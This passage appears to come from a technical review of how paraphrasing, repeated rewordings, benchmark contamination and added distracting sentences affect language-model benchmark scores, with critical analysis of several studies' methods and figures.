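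### Synonyms and sentence structure

A paraphrase can change the words, the sentence structure or both. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested each kind of change separately on 23 models, from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, while changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.64.

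For the synonym set, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote each whole item. It was instructed to use suitable synonyms, keep the meaning and any specialist terms, and list every replacement.

For the structural set, a parser first identified the subject, objects and other main parts of each sentence, and fixed rules determined which changes were possible. For instance, an active sentence with a direct object could become passive unless its main verb was "have". The program picked one possible change at random, and the same Llama model applied it to the main clause only.

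Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on grammar. They may be right, but other differences between the two sets would also make accuracy drop more on the synonym set. Its substitutions could occur anywhere in an item, while the structural set rearranged only main clauses and left a sentence unchanged if no rule applied. They didn't match the severity of the two kinds of change.

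The synonym set also changed the answer options, which is a bigger problem. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriting model had been instructed to keep specialist terms, but it replaced these names of psychological theories. A reader could still work out the answer, but would have to recognise a disguised name as well as know the theory. The team reports no later check of the rewritten items, so the number with this fault is unknown.

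Results on SQuAD suggest that protecting the answer from rewriting matters. SQuAD asks models to find the answer to a question in a passage, and the rewriting model had to leave the answer string in the passage unchanged. On a score that gives credit for partly matching answers, synonyms lowered performance by 3.38 points and structural changes lowered it by 2.72. The difference between the two is less than one point, compared with six on MMLU. SQuAD differs from MMLU in many other ways, so protecting the answer may not fully explain the smaller difference, but the 7.72-point drop on MMLU shouldn't be read as the effect of ordinary synonyms.

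GPT-5-mini, which both studies tested, lost 2.2 points on MMLU when C-BOD rephrased the full question but kept the options fixed, and 9.3 points when Kostić and colleagues substituted synonyms. Its clean accuracy was 90.56% in one study and 80.0% in the other. This gap, caused by differences in set-up, is larger than either drop, so only drops measured within one study are safe to compare.

Even a large drop in accuracy may leave the ranking of models almost unchanged. Kostić and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings before and after each type of paraphrase. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On MMLU, it was 0.98 for synonym changes and 0.99 for structural changes. Rankings changed more on SQuAD, where the models' scores were closer together. Under structural changes, GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th place to 9th.

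### Flips behind a small average

Tests that reword each question several times show that a small drop in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of questions, using paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks. Average accuracy typically fell by 0 to 5 points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wording and 89.7% averaged over all wordings. Some scores rose. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B went from 47.4% to 49.9%.

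The team also took a majority vote over the answers to each question's different wordings. GPT-4.1's majority answer on GSM8K was right 93.6% of the time, almost as often as its answer to the original wording. Most of its drop in accuracy therefore came from occasional errors on questions it usually got right.

They report that on some tests up to 23% of questions had a different result under the majority vote than under the original wording. Not all of these changes are between right and wrong, because SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, also has a "not attempted" category. GPT-3.5's result on SimpleQA changed for 21.8% of questions, but it got only 9.1% right with the original wording and 6.8% right by majority vote. At most 15.9% of questions could therefore have changed to or from a right answer, and only if no question was right both times. The remaining changes must be between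 a wrong answer and no answer.

A model can also give different answers to the same wording, so some flips may have nothing to do with paraphrasing. A follow-up study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), had four models answer seven wordings of each question, five times per wording, with some randomness in their word choices. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when they were the same. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed, so roughly 10 of those 17 points come from the wording. A test that asks each version only once can't separate the two effects. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the disagreement between repeated runs of one wording but doesn't eliminate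 it, since they still disagreed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

BenchDrift, by Thakur and colleagues, tested eight open-weight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard (a set of harder maths problems). It used many more variants of each problem, about 20 on average. The table gives the GSM8K results. "Worst" is worst-case accuracy, with the original wording included, and "best" counts a problem if the model answered at least one version correctly. The last column gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong in at least one variant.

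| Model | Worst | Reported | Best | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2% | 86.2% | 98.2% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 48.0% | 88.8% | 91% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 1.4% | 48.0% | 88.6% | 97% |

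Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original problems, 38.2% in the worst case, and 99.2% in the best case. Across all 24 pairs of model and benchmark, the gap between worst and best cases averaged 74.7 points.

Qwen3-8B's row looks wrong. Thakur and colleagues report 48.0% accuracy on the original problems, while Faghih and colleagues measured 93.2% on a different sample of the same benchmark. The two teams' scores differ by less than 4 points for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the different samples can't explain a 45-point gap. A limit on reply length could explain it, if it cut the model off before it reached an answer.

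BenchDrift's range is also wider than ordinary paraphrasing would produce. Its 32 kinds of change include putting the problem in the voice of a farmer or a detective, writing it as program variables, and splitting it into a series of smaller questions. Splitting the problem made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, and adding extra whitespace made 11.7% wrong. In their follow-up study, Faghih and colleagues used plainer paraphrases, and people agreed with the automatic checks on 97 to 98% of the pairs they judged. The median model's result depended on the wording for 20% to 24% of GSM8K questions, compared with 61% for Phi-4 in BenchDrift.

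The number of variants explains little of that difference. Faghih and colleagues typically used 7 to 10 wordings per question, and when Thakur and colleagues cut their test to eight variants per problem, they still found 88% of the problems that flipped with the full set. Most of the gap must come from the choice of models, the kinds of change and the checking, which involved no people in BenchDrift.

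### Why strong models have more to lose

For each model, Thakur and colleagues took the share of problems it answered correctly in the original wording but incorrectly in a variant, and subtracted the share for which the reverse was true. This net loss rose almost linearly with the model's reported accuracy (a correlation of 0.98), and every model above 60% accuracy lost more than it gained. They conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording.

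Much of this is arithmetic, because a model can only lose answers it had right and gain answers it had wrong. Let $A$ be reported accuracy, $f$ the share of correct answers that at least one variant breaks, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that at least one variant fixes. Then

$$\text{broken} - \text{fixed} = fA - r(1-A) = (f+r)A - r.$$

If every model had the same $f$ and $r$, the change in accuracy would be a linear function of $A$. For example, if both rates are 20%, a model with 90% accuracy loses 18 points and gains 2, while a model with 30% accuracy loses 6 and gains 14. Paraphrasing affects 20% of each model's answers, but the net changes can make the stronger model look fragile and the weaker one look as if it has hidden ability.

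The last column of the BenchDrift table removes this effect by dividing the losses by the number of correct answers. By this measure, the strong models are more robust. On GSM8K, the two strongest lost about 60% of their correct answers to at least one variant, compared with 94% for Mistral-7B.

On multiple-choice tests, even relative drops in accuracy will look larger for better models, because random guessing scores about 25% on four options and paraphrasing can't lower that expected score. If two models each start guessing on 5% of the questions they previously answered without guessing, one that starts at 90% accuracy falls by 3.25 points, a relative drop of 3.6%. One that starts at 30% answered only about 7% of the questions without guessing, so it falls by 0.25 points, a relative drop of 0.8%.

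On MMLU, Cohen-Inger and colleagues found larger relative drops in more accurate open-weight models, and Kostić and colleagues found larger drops in bigger models (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of model size). At least part of this pattern arises because weak models already score close to chance and have little accuracy to lose. In Kostić and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, where guessing would give about 25%, and lost only 0.9 points when words were replaced with synonyms. On SQuAD, where guessing rarely succeeds, bigger models lost less (a correlation of −0.47). Stronger models may still be more sensitive to paraphrasing on MMLU, possibly because they have memorised the questions' wording.

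### How the number of variants lowers worst-case accuracy

Suppose each variant has the same chance $p$ of breaking a correct answer, whatever happened on the other variants. The share of correct answers that survive $k$ variants is then $(1-p)^k$. With $p = 4.3\%$ and a starting accuracy of 93.4%, like Phi-4's:

| Number of variants | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that survive all of them | 95.7% | 80.3% | 64.4% | 41.5% | 11.1% |
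| Worst-case accuracy | 89.4% | 75.0% | 60.2% | 38.8% | 10.4% |

With 20 variants, the calculated worst-case accuracy is 38.8%, close to Phi-4's actual 38.2%. A model that fails about one rewording in 23 can therefore lose more than half its score. With 50 variants, the same model would score 10.4%.

Real flips aren't independent, though. If a model can only partly work out a problem, it's likely to fail several versions of it, while it may solve every version of an easy problem. BenchDrift's data show this. Thakur and colleagues drew random subsets of each problem's variants and counted the problems with at least one flip in either direction. With one variant, about 20% of problems flipped. The last row shows the share expected if each additional variant also independently flipped 20% of problems.

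| Variants per problem | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a flip, measured | 20% | 50% | 59% | 62% |
| Problems with a flip, if independent | 20% | 68% | 83% | 89% |

The measured share levels off because later variants often flip problems that earlier ones had already flipped. The 4.3% calculated for Phi-4 is therefore probably too low. If its failures cluster on the same problems, it must fail more than 4.3% of rewordings on average to reach a worst case of 38.2%.

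Faghih and colleagues give a formula that allows for the clustering. Let $A_q$ be the chance that a model answers question $q$ correctly in a randomly chosen wording. The expected share of questions it answers correctly in all $k$ wordings is

$$\text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\left[A_q^{\,k}\right],$$

where the average runs over questions. The formula raises each question's chance to the power $k$ before averaging, so the result depends on how the failures are spread. Take two invented models that both average 90%. Model C has a 90% chance on every question. Model D always gets 80% of the questions right and has an even chance on the other 20%. Over five wordings, C answers 59% of questions correctly every time and D answers 81%. Over 20 wordings, C falls to 12% while D stays at 80%.

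Real models show smaller gaps of this kind. On MMLU, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had average accuracies within 0.1 points of each other across all wordings. Llama-3 scored 10.0 points higher when a model had to answer all five wordings of a question correctly, but 9.3 points lower when one correct answer was enough. A company that feeds a model's output straight into other software would prefer Llama-3, since nobody would catch the occasional failure. Someone who can check an answer and rephrase the question would do better with Llama-3.1.

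### Newer models and Humanity's First Exam

Paraphrase tests tend to lag behind the newest models. The follow-up study by Faghih and colleagues dates from October 2026, and its most recent OpenAI model is GPT-5.4-Mini. On a test of calling software functions correctly, GPT-5.4-Mini averaged about the same over all wordings as the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. It scored 9.6 points higher when a model had to succeed on all five wordings, but 6.8 points lower when one success was enough.

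The same study tested whether step-by-step reasoning makes models more consistent across wordings by switching on the built-in "thinking" mode of six Qwen3 models. On GSM8K, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording grew faster than accuracy on the original wording for all six models. On MMLU, average accuracy fell by 3.0 points, but the share answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. Qwen3-8B became less reliable across wordings even though its accuracy on the original questions rose by 6.2 points. Reasoning seems to help models handle rewording in arithmetic, where they can check their steps, but not in an exam that mostly tests knowledge.

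*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested 18 more recent models in November 2026. Its 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photo that aren't steaming, are grouped into 136 families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt and succeeded at least once in every family. When these five had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the related prompts in a family, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

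These gaps may partly reflect differences in difficulty between questions, so they can't be read as drops from paraphrasing. Each family consists of a seed prompt and what Kelly and colleagues call closely related variants, which Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes as "slight variations" of a task. A paraphrase must ask the same question and keep the same answer, but a closely related task may ask a slightly different question, which a model can fail because it is harder.

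The score also reflects both the variants and the repeated attempts at each prompt. If a model answered each prompt once and got 96% right, the 4% it failed could affect at most 16% of the four-prompt families, so it would score at least 84%. Yet one of the top five scored 80.5%, so repeated attempts must account for part of the loss.

A seed prompt qualified only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The test therefore concentrates on known weak spots and doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. Many of the prompts include images, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks, where rewording the text wouldn't fix the errors.

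## Testing whether memorised wording explains the paraphrase drop

A model may lose accuracy on paraphrased questions because it was trained on the originals and depends on their exact wording, or because it handles varied wording badly in general, even in new questions. Cohen-Inger and colleagues took the drops in their C-BOD tests as a sign of overfitting to benchmark wording, while Navarro Carranza named both explanations for a similar drop without separating them. If memorisation causes the drop, the benchmark score is too high, but rewording a new question does not reduce accuracy. A general weakness affects all users, including those who ask new questions.

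### What each explanation predicts

Let $S(s)$ be the accuracy a model would have at perturbation strength $s$ if it had never met the questions, and let $M(s)$ be the extra accuracy it gets from having met them. The drop then has two parts:

$$\text{drop}(s) = \big[S(0) - S(s)\big] + \big[M(0) - M(s)\big].$$

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to rewording in general, and the second is the accuracy lost because memory helps less. For an unpublished question, $M$ is zero, so only the first bracket remains.

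| Comparison | If memorised wording causes the drop | If rewording is hard in general |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new benchmarks | Larger drop on old ones, which have had longer to enter training data | Similar drops, if the questions are alike |
| Freshly written questions | No drop | The same drop as on public questions |
| Paraphrases at growing distance | Accuracy falls, then levels off once memory no longer helps | Accuracy can keep falling |

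The last comparison is the weakest. Memory might fail at the first changed word or fade gradually, so a falling curve fits either explanation.

### Database questions at growing distance

In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh and colleagues combined the first and last comparisons. They tested how well six models translated questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and counted an answer as correct if the query returned the right result. The questions came from three older benchmarks and a newer one, BIRD. The models were tested on the ten GPT-5 paraphrases of each question, ranked by how much they changed its sentence structure.

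| Benchmark | Released | Accuracy relative to the original questions | Mean Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | Lower from rank 1, by more than 10 points at ranks 8 to 10 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | Steady or slightly higher up to rank 3, then falling | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | Slightly higher at first, falling below the originals from about rank 6 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | Close to the originals at every rank | −0.35 |

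Tau is −1 here if accuracy falls at every step from rank 1 to rank 10. It doesn't measure the size of the fall, so a model that lost a tenth of a point per rank would score −1. On BIRD, the confidence interval included zero for five of the six models.

Accuracy drops more on the older benchmarks, as expected if models have memorised the wording of their questions. Safarzadeh and colleagues argue that a general weakness would have affected all four benchmarks alike, especially as BIRD's questions are the most complex. They also checked whether the distant paraphrases were longer or shared fewer words with the originals, and neither explained the decline.

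Their examples suggest another reason for the drop on Spider. The original question about the singers asks for "all distinct countries", and the correct query uses the SQL keyword DISTINCT, which removes duplicates. The team's four printed paraphrases use "unique" or "different" instead, and the model left out the keyword for three of them. The original wording may have supplied part of the code, so a model that had never seen Spider could make the same mistake.

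On BIRD, the rewording may have made some questions easier. The team's published instructions for GPT-5 contain the correct SQL query and the database's structure, but not the original question. In one BIRD example, "under the jurisdiction of the Elementary School District" became "with a DOC value of 52", which names the column and value the query needs. BIRD supplies this code as a hint anyway, so the rewording may have helped little here. Still, neither explanation predicts that models will do better on paraphrases than on the originals, as most did at BIRD's first few ranks.

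The comparison by age is also weaker than it seems with four benchmarks. The same group of researchers led the work on all three older ones, so BIRD differs from them in style as well as age. The six models came out in 2024 or 2025, at least a year after BIRD, so BIRD could have been in their training data too.

*SPENCE* also tested Spider paraphrases written by Llama-4 Maverick instead of GPT-5. Three models lost 6 to 8 points at rank 10, compared with more than 10 points on GPT-5's paraphrases. *SPENCE* didn't repeat this check on BIRD. The paper is good evidence that the paraphrase drop depends on the benchmark, but only weak evidence that memorisation is the reason.

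### Release dates as a test

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found less of a pattern in a wider comparison, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: RACE and SciQ (2017), ARC-C and OpenBookQA (2018), HellaSwag (2019) and MMLU (2020). GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question. The team then built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly picking one wording of every question, which gave a range of scores for each model.

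They labelled a model "Over" if its score on the original wording was above this middle half, "In" if it was inside, and "Under" if it was below. On MMLU, 28 models were Over, 5 were In and 1 was Under. If the original wording were no different from the others, about 17 models would be In and the rest would split evenly between Over and Under. The original wording clearly had an advantage, but the labels don't show how large it was. With thousands of questions the range is narrow, so even a small drop can get a model labelled Over.

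Across the six benchmarks, the correlation between release date and the number of Over models was −0.33. Older benchmarks tended to have more Over models, which is consistent with memorisation. But with only six points, a correlation must reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Lunardi and colleagues call overfitting to older benchmarks a conjecture, and the data don't support a stronger claim. The newest benchmark dates from 2020, so all six could have been in the training data of most of the models.

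Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, had the same problem when they tried to sort models by whether they could have seen a benchmark. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison. A larger set of 69 models had a few, but they were old and weak, so exposure was confounded with ability. The estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, changed sign depending on how Xiao and Cheng weighted the questions.

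### Drops without memorisation, and memorisation without drops

Paraphrasing can make a question harder for every model. In HellaSwag, models pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, and the wrong options are designed to be tempting. Xiao and Cheng found that models they treated as uncontaminated scored about 21 points lower on a paraphrased version. This drop was as large as the one for models deliberately trained on the test questions, so a tester could not tell from the drop alone whether a model had memorised HellaSwag.

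Paraphrasing can also raise accuracy. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions rose from 58.8% to 67.7% when the questions were reworded. Faghih and colleagues found a smaller rise for Llama-3.1 8B on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, from 49.2% to 52.4% averaged over all wordings. Memorised answers can't explain why a model gets the original wrong and a paraphrase right, so wording must also matter for some other reason.

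The opposite error is to conclude that a model wasn't trained on the test problems because its accuracy doesn't drop when they are paraphrased. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-13B on reworded GSM8K test problems. Its score on the original problems rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, although it had never trained on their exact wording. The gain carried over from one wording to another, so $M(s)$ can be almost as large as $M(0)$. The second bracket is then close to zero, and a paraphrase test doesn't detect that the model was trained on the test problems.

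Xiao and Cheng measured this blind spot using models with a known training history. They subtracted a clean model's accuracy drop from each contaminated model's drop to remove the effect of harder paraphrases. Models trained on the original test questions dropped 18.7 points more than the clean model, while those trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions dropped 1.2 points less. Models trained on the paraphrased test questions dropped 9.1 points less than the clean model, so they looked more robust. They were tested on the same paraphrases they had trained on, and different ones would probably have brought the difference closer to zero.

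Even with ordinary contamination, most of the score inflation remains when the problems are reworded. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) deliberately trained models on GSM8K test problems and estimated how much this inflated their scores, first against paraphrases and then against newly generated problems. Among the models whose contamination the paraphrase test detected, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large against new problems, so the paraphrase drop captured less than half of it.

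### Newly written questions as a control

New questions avoid this limitation because no model can have trained on them in any wording, but it is difficult to make them as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a requested number of solution steps. A second group solved every problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. The team then selected problems so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

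Several checks suggested that GSM1k closely matches GSM8K. People asked to find the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, though the performance of such early models is a poor measure of difficulty.

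Accuracy on GSM1k was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K, with consistent gaps for the Phi and Mistral families. The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation. But Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new GSM1k problems.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set formal criteria for matching new questions to public ones. Their new questions about common misconceptions, modelled on part of TruthfulQA, had to pass four tests. Older models had to do equally well on both sets, the texts had to be similar in meaning overall, and both a trained classifier and people had to be unable to tell the sets apart. Of 20 newer models, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. Passing the tests doesn't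 prove that the sets are equally hard, though. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difficulty comparison was 7 to 8 points, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

More recent benchmarks often keep some questions private from the start. *GIM* (2026), which tests tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has 615 public and 205 private items. Ability estimates from the two sets were close for 47 model configurations. The median difference would change a model's chance of solving a question from 50% to about 53% or 47%. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half than on the private half. An easier public half would raise every model's score, but it wouldn't readily explain why the gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source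 ones. The team treats the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof of memorisation.

Another approach is to compare a model's accuracy on questions based on material from before and after its training cutoff. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on the later questions. However, only three questions used material from after GPT-5.4's cutoff.

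Testing on new questions can also miss some effects of contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained three models on a realistic number of reworded or restructured items from half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy on the other half, which the models hadn't trained on, was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. A model can therefore get better at a benchmark's type of question without having seen the particular items. A model that has improved this way will also do better on new questions that closely imitate the old ones, so the comparison will understate how much the public score exceeds the model's ability on other tasks.

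### Comparing four accuracies

One case from Xiao and Cheng's data shows why neither control is enough alone. Compared with the typical public model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat did 16.4 points better on GSM8K's original wording than on paraphrases, but only 6.1 points better than on new problems. If memorised wording caused the whole 16.4-point difference, the difference between the original wording and new problems should be at least as large. Dekoninck and colleagues, who collected the data, found no significant inflation for this model on new GSM8K problems. Much of the 16.4-point difference is therefore probably due to chance or a weakness with the paraphrases.

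A direct test would paraphrase the new problems too. This gives four accuracies, and the tester compares the drop on public questions with the drop on new ones:

$$\text{excess drop} = (\text{public original} - \text{public paraphrased}) - (\text{new original} - \text{new paraphrased}).$$

If rewording, apart from any effect of memorisation, lowers accuracy by the same amount in both sets, the first bracket of the earlier formula cancels and the excess drop equals $M(0) - M(s)$, the part due to memorised wording. The invented figures below show three patterns.

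| Explanation | Public, original | Public, paraphrased | New, original | New, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised wording | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| General weakness with rewording | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Memory that survives rewording | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

A test with only public questions can't distinguish the first two rows, because both have a 10-point drop. The third row has no drop, but its public score is still 10 points too high, which only the new questions show. Dekoninck and colleagues had data for three of these four cells, but they didn't paraphrase their new problems. Neither did Xiao and Cheng, who reused their data.

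The same writer or model should paraphrase both sets at several matched strengths, using the same rules and validator. If the new questions are harder, the two drops are not directly comparable, since a model at 60% has fewer right answers to lose than one at 90%. Using all four sets to test models known to be uncontaminated would show how much of the excess drop comes from such differences.

The design also needs many questions, because it subtracts one noisy drop from another. If 15% of answers flip when questions are paraphrased, two sets the size of GSM1k give a margin of error of about 3 points on the difference between the drops. That is precise enough to test whether memorisation explains a 10-point drop like Spider's, but not the 2-point drops typical of C-BOD on MMLU. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 11,500 questions in each set.

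## How accuracy falls as distracting text is added

Adding distracting text leaves a question's original sentences in place, so memorised wording is a less likely cause of a drop in accuracy than it is with paraphrases. When testers add enough irrelevant sentences to grade-school maths problems, small models can lose 20 to 50 points of accuracy, while the strongest models tested lose 3 or 4. Added numbers and on-topic details reduce accuracy far more than neutral filler of the same length.

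### One irrelevant sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, GSM-IC, made by adding one irrelevant sentence at a time to 100 problems from GSM8K. When its prompt included a worked example, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems but averaged 72.4% with the extra sentence.

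The team wrote the distracting sentences from templates, which let them vary the topic, the person named and the size of the number. The table gives accuracy for each choice. A "similar" number is within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution.

| Added sentence | Codex | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| On topic / off topic | 63.1% / 80.7% | 63.3% / 72.9% |
| Names a character's relative or neighbour / names someone new | 68.3% / 76.6% | 68.7% / 68.1% |
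| Similar number / very different number | 70.2% / 74.6% | 67.2% / 69.6% |

The topic of the added sentence mattered most. Shared names lowered Codex's accuracy by about 8 points but left GPT-3.5's almost unchanged, and a plausible number lowered either model's accuracy by only a few points. In one problem that Codex got wrong, a woman buys a bar of soap every 2 months, and the added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every 10 months. Codex calculated the cost of the soap as if the woman bought it every 10 months.

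Codex solved only 6 of the 100 problems in every version, but this is a strict worst-case test because each problem had about 40 versions. The 95% starting accuracy is also inflated, because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. The same prompt scored about 60% on an unselected set. Some of the correct answers on the selected problems were probably lucky, and almost any change to the prompt would have made a few of them wrong.

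### How GSM-DC builds and scores a problem

GSM-IC never adds more than one sentence, so it gives a single point on a robustness curve. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, designed GSM-DC to control the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps separately. A program generates each problem as follows:

1. It draws a dependency graph, in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity is calculated from another. The arrows never form a loop, so no quantity depends on itself.
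2. It picks a quantity to ask about and finds the chain of calculations that leads to it. This is the solution path. For example, the arts campus has 3 supermarkets, the science park has 1 more market than that, and the arts campus has 4 times as many meat markets as the science park has markets.
3. It adds distractor nodes off the path. A distractor may be a free-standing fact, such as the number of supermarkets on the engineering campus. It may also use quantities from the path, such as a count of seafood shops that equals the sum of the other three counts. Nothing on the path ever depends on a distractor, so the answer can't change.
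4. It turns every node into a sentence and shuffles the distractors in with the sentences that matter.

All arithmetic is modulo 5, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5. The number of meat markets is 4 × 4 = 16, so the answer is 1.

A second program checks the model's written solution. Step accuracy gives credit only if every equation is correct and uses quantities the model has already defined. Path accuracy ignores arithmetic mistakes and measures whether the model used the right quantities. Answer accuracy depends only on the final number. The program counts defining an unneeded quantity as an error, so a model that calculates the seafood total when it isn't needed can reach the right answer and still fail the check.

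### Accuracy from 1 to 15 distractors

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five reasoning steps, using 100 problems for each condition. Accuracy fell as distractors accumulated, and it fell further on problems with more steps. These are the two results they quote for five-step problems:

| Model | Step accuracy, 1 distractor | Step accuracy, 15 distractors | Drop in points | Relative drop |
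|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-Beta | 43% | 19% | 24 | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 2% | 24 | 92% |

The paper describes GPT-4.1's decline as steeper, which is true only in relative terms. The curves start at one distractor, so they don't show accuracy without distractors or how much the first one lowers it.

The low starting scores reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the effect of distraction. GPT-4.1 gets about 94% of ordinary GSM8K problems right, but here it has to do unfamiliar arithmetic and write every step in a fixed form. In one failure shown in the paper, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0, when the answer modulo 5 is 4. Answer accuracy stayed higher than step accuracy as distractors increased, perhaps partly because there are only five possible answers, so a random guess is right one time in five.

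### Does error follow a power law?

Yang and colleagues report that the error rate $E$ grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors $m$:

$$E(m) \propto m^{\delta}.$$

For Grok-3-Beta, they put the exponent $\delta$ at about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. The five-step figure doesn't match their own results. Grok-3-Beta's error rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with fifteen, which gives

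$$\delta = \frac{\ln(81/57)}{\ln 15} \approx 0.13.$$

With an exponent of 0.49, error would grow 3.8-fold between 1 and 15 distractors. Starting from 57%, it would reach 215%.

The points between these two can't explain the difference. The usual way to estimate the exponent is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of $E$ and $m$. If error rises steadily from 57% to 81% and the fit weights all 15 distractor counts equally, the slope can't exceed about 0.19. Sampling noise is also too small to explain the difference, since with 100 problems per point the margin of error on the 0.13 estimate is about 0.07.

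The paper and its appendices don't explain how the team fitted the exponents, over what range, or how well the curves fit the data. The team may have fitted something other than the error rate. Using the odds of an error (the error rate divided by the accuracy) gives an exponent of 0.43 for Grok-3-Beta, which is closer to the stated value, but 1.05 for GPT-4.1, even though the team describes the two models' slopes as similar. The exponents are best left unused until someone refits the raw data.

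A power law for the error rate can't hold indefinitely, because error can't exceed 100%. With an exponent of 0.13, Grok-3-Beta would reach that limit at about 76 distractors. GPT-4.1 already has a 98% error rate with 15 distractors, and its exponent of about 0.10 would take it past 100% at 19. The actual error curves must flatten before then, so an exponent fitted near 100% error mostly reflects that limit.

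### Five levels of added sentences

Sun and colleagues give a fuller set of curves for GSM8K, including clean accuracy. The table shows accuracy at their five levels when the added sentences contain numbers. The last column shows accuracy at the highest level when the added sentences contain no numbers. "Equal" and "double" are relative to the number of sentences in the original problem.

| Model | Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | Equal | Double | Double, no numbers |
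|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 94.3% | 93.7% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 92.2% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 84.5% | 83.4% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 67.3% | 90.2% |
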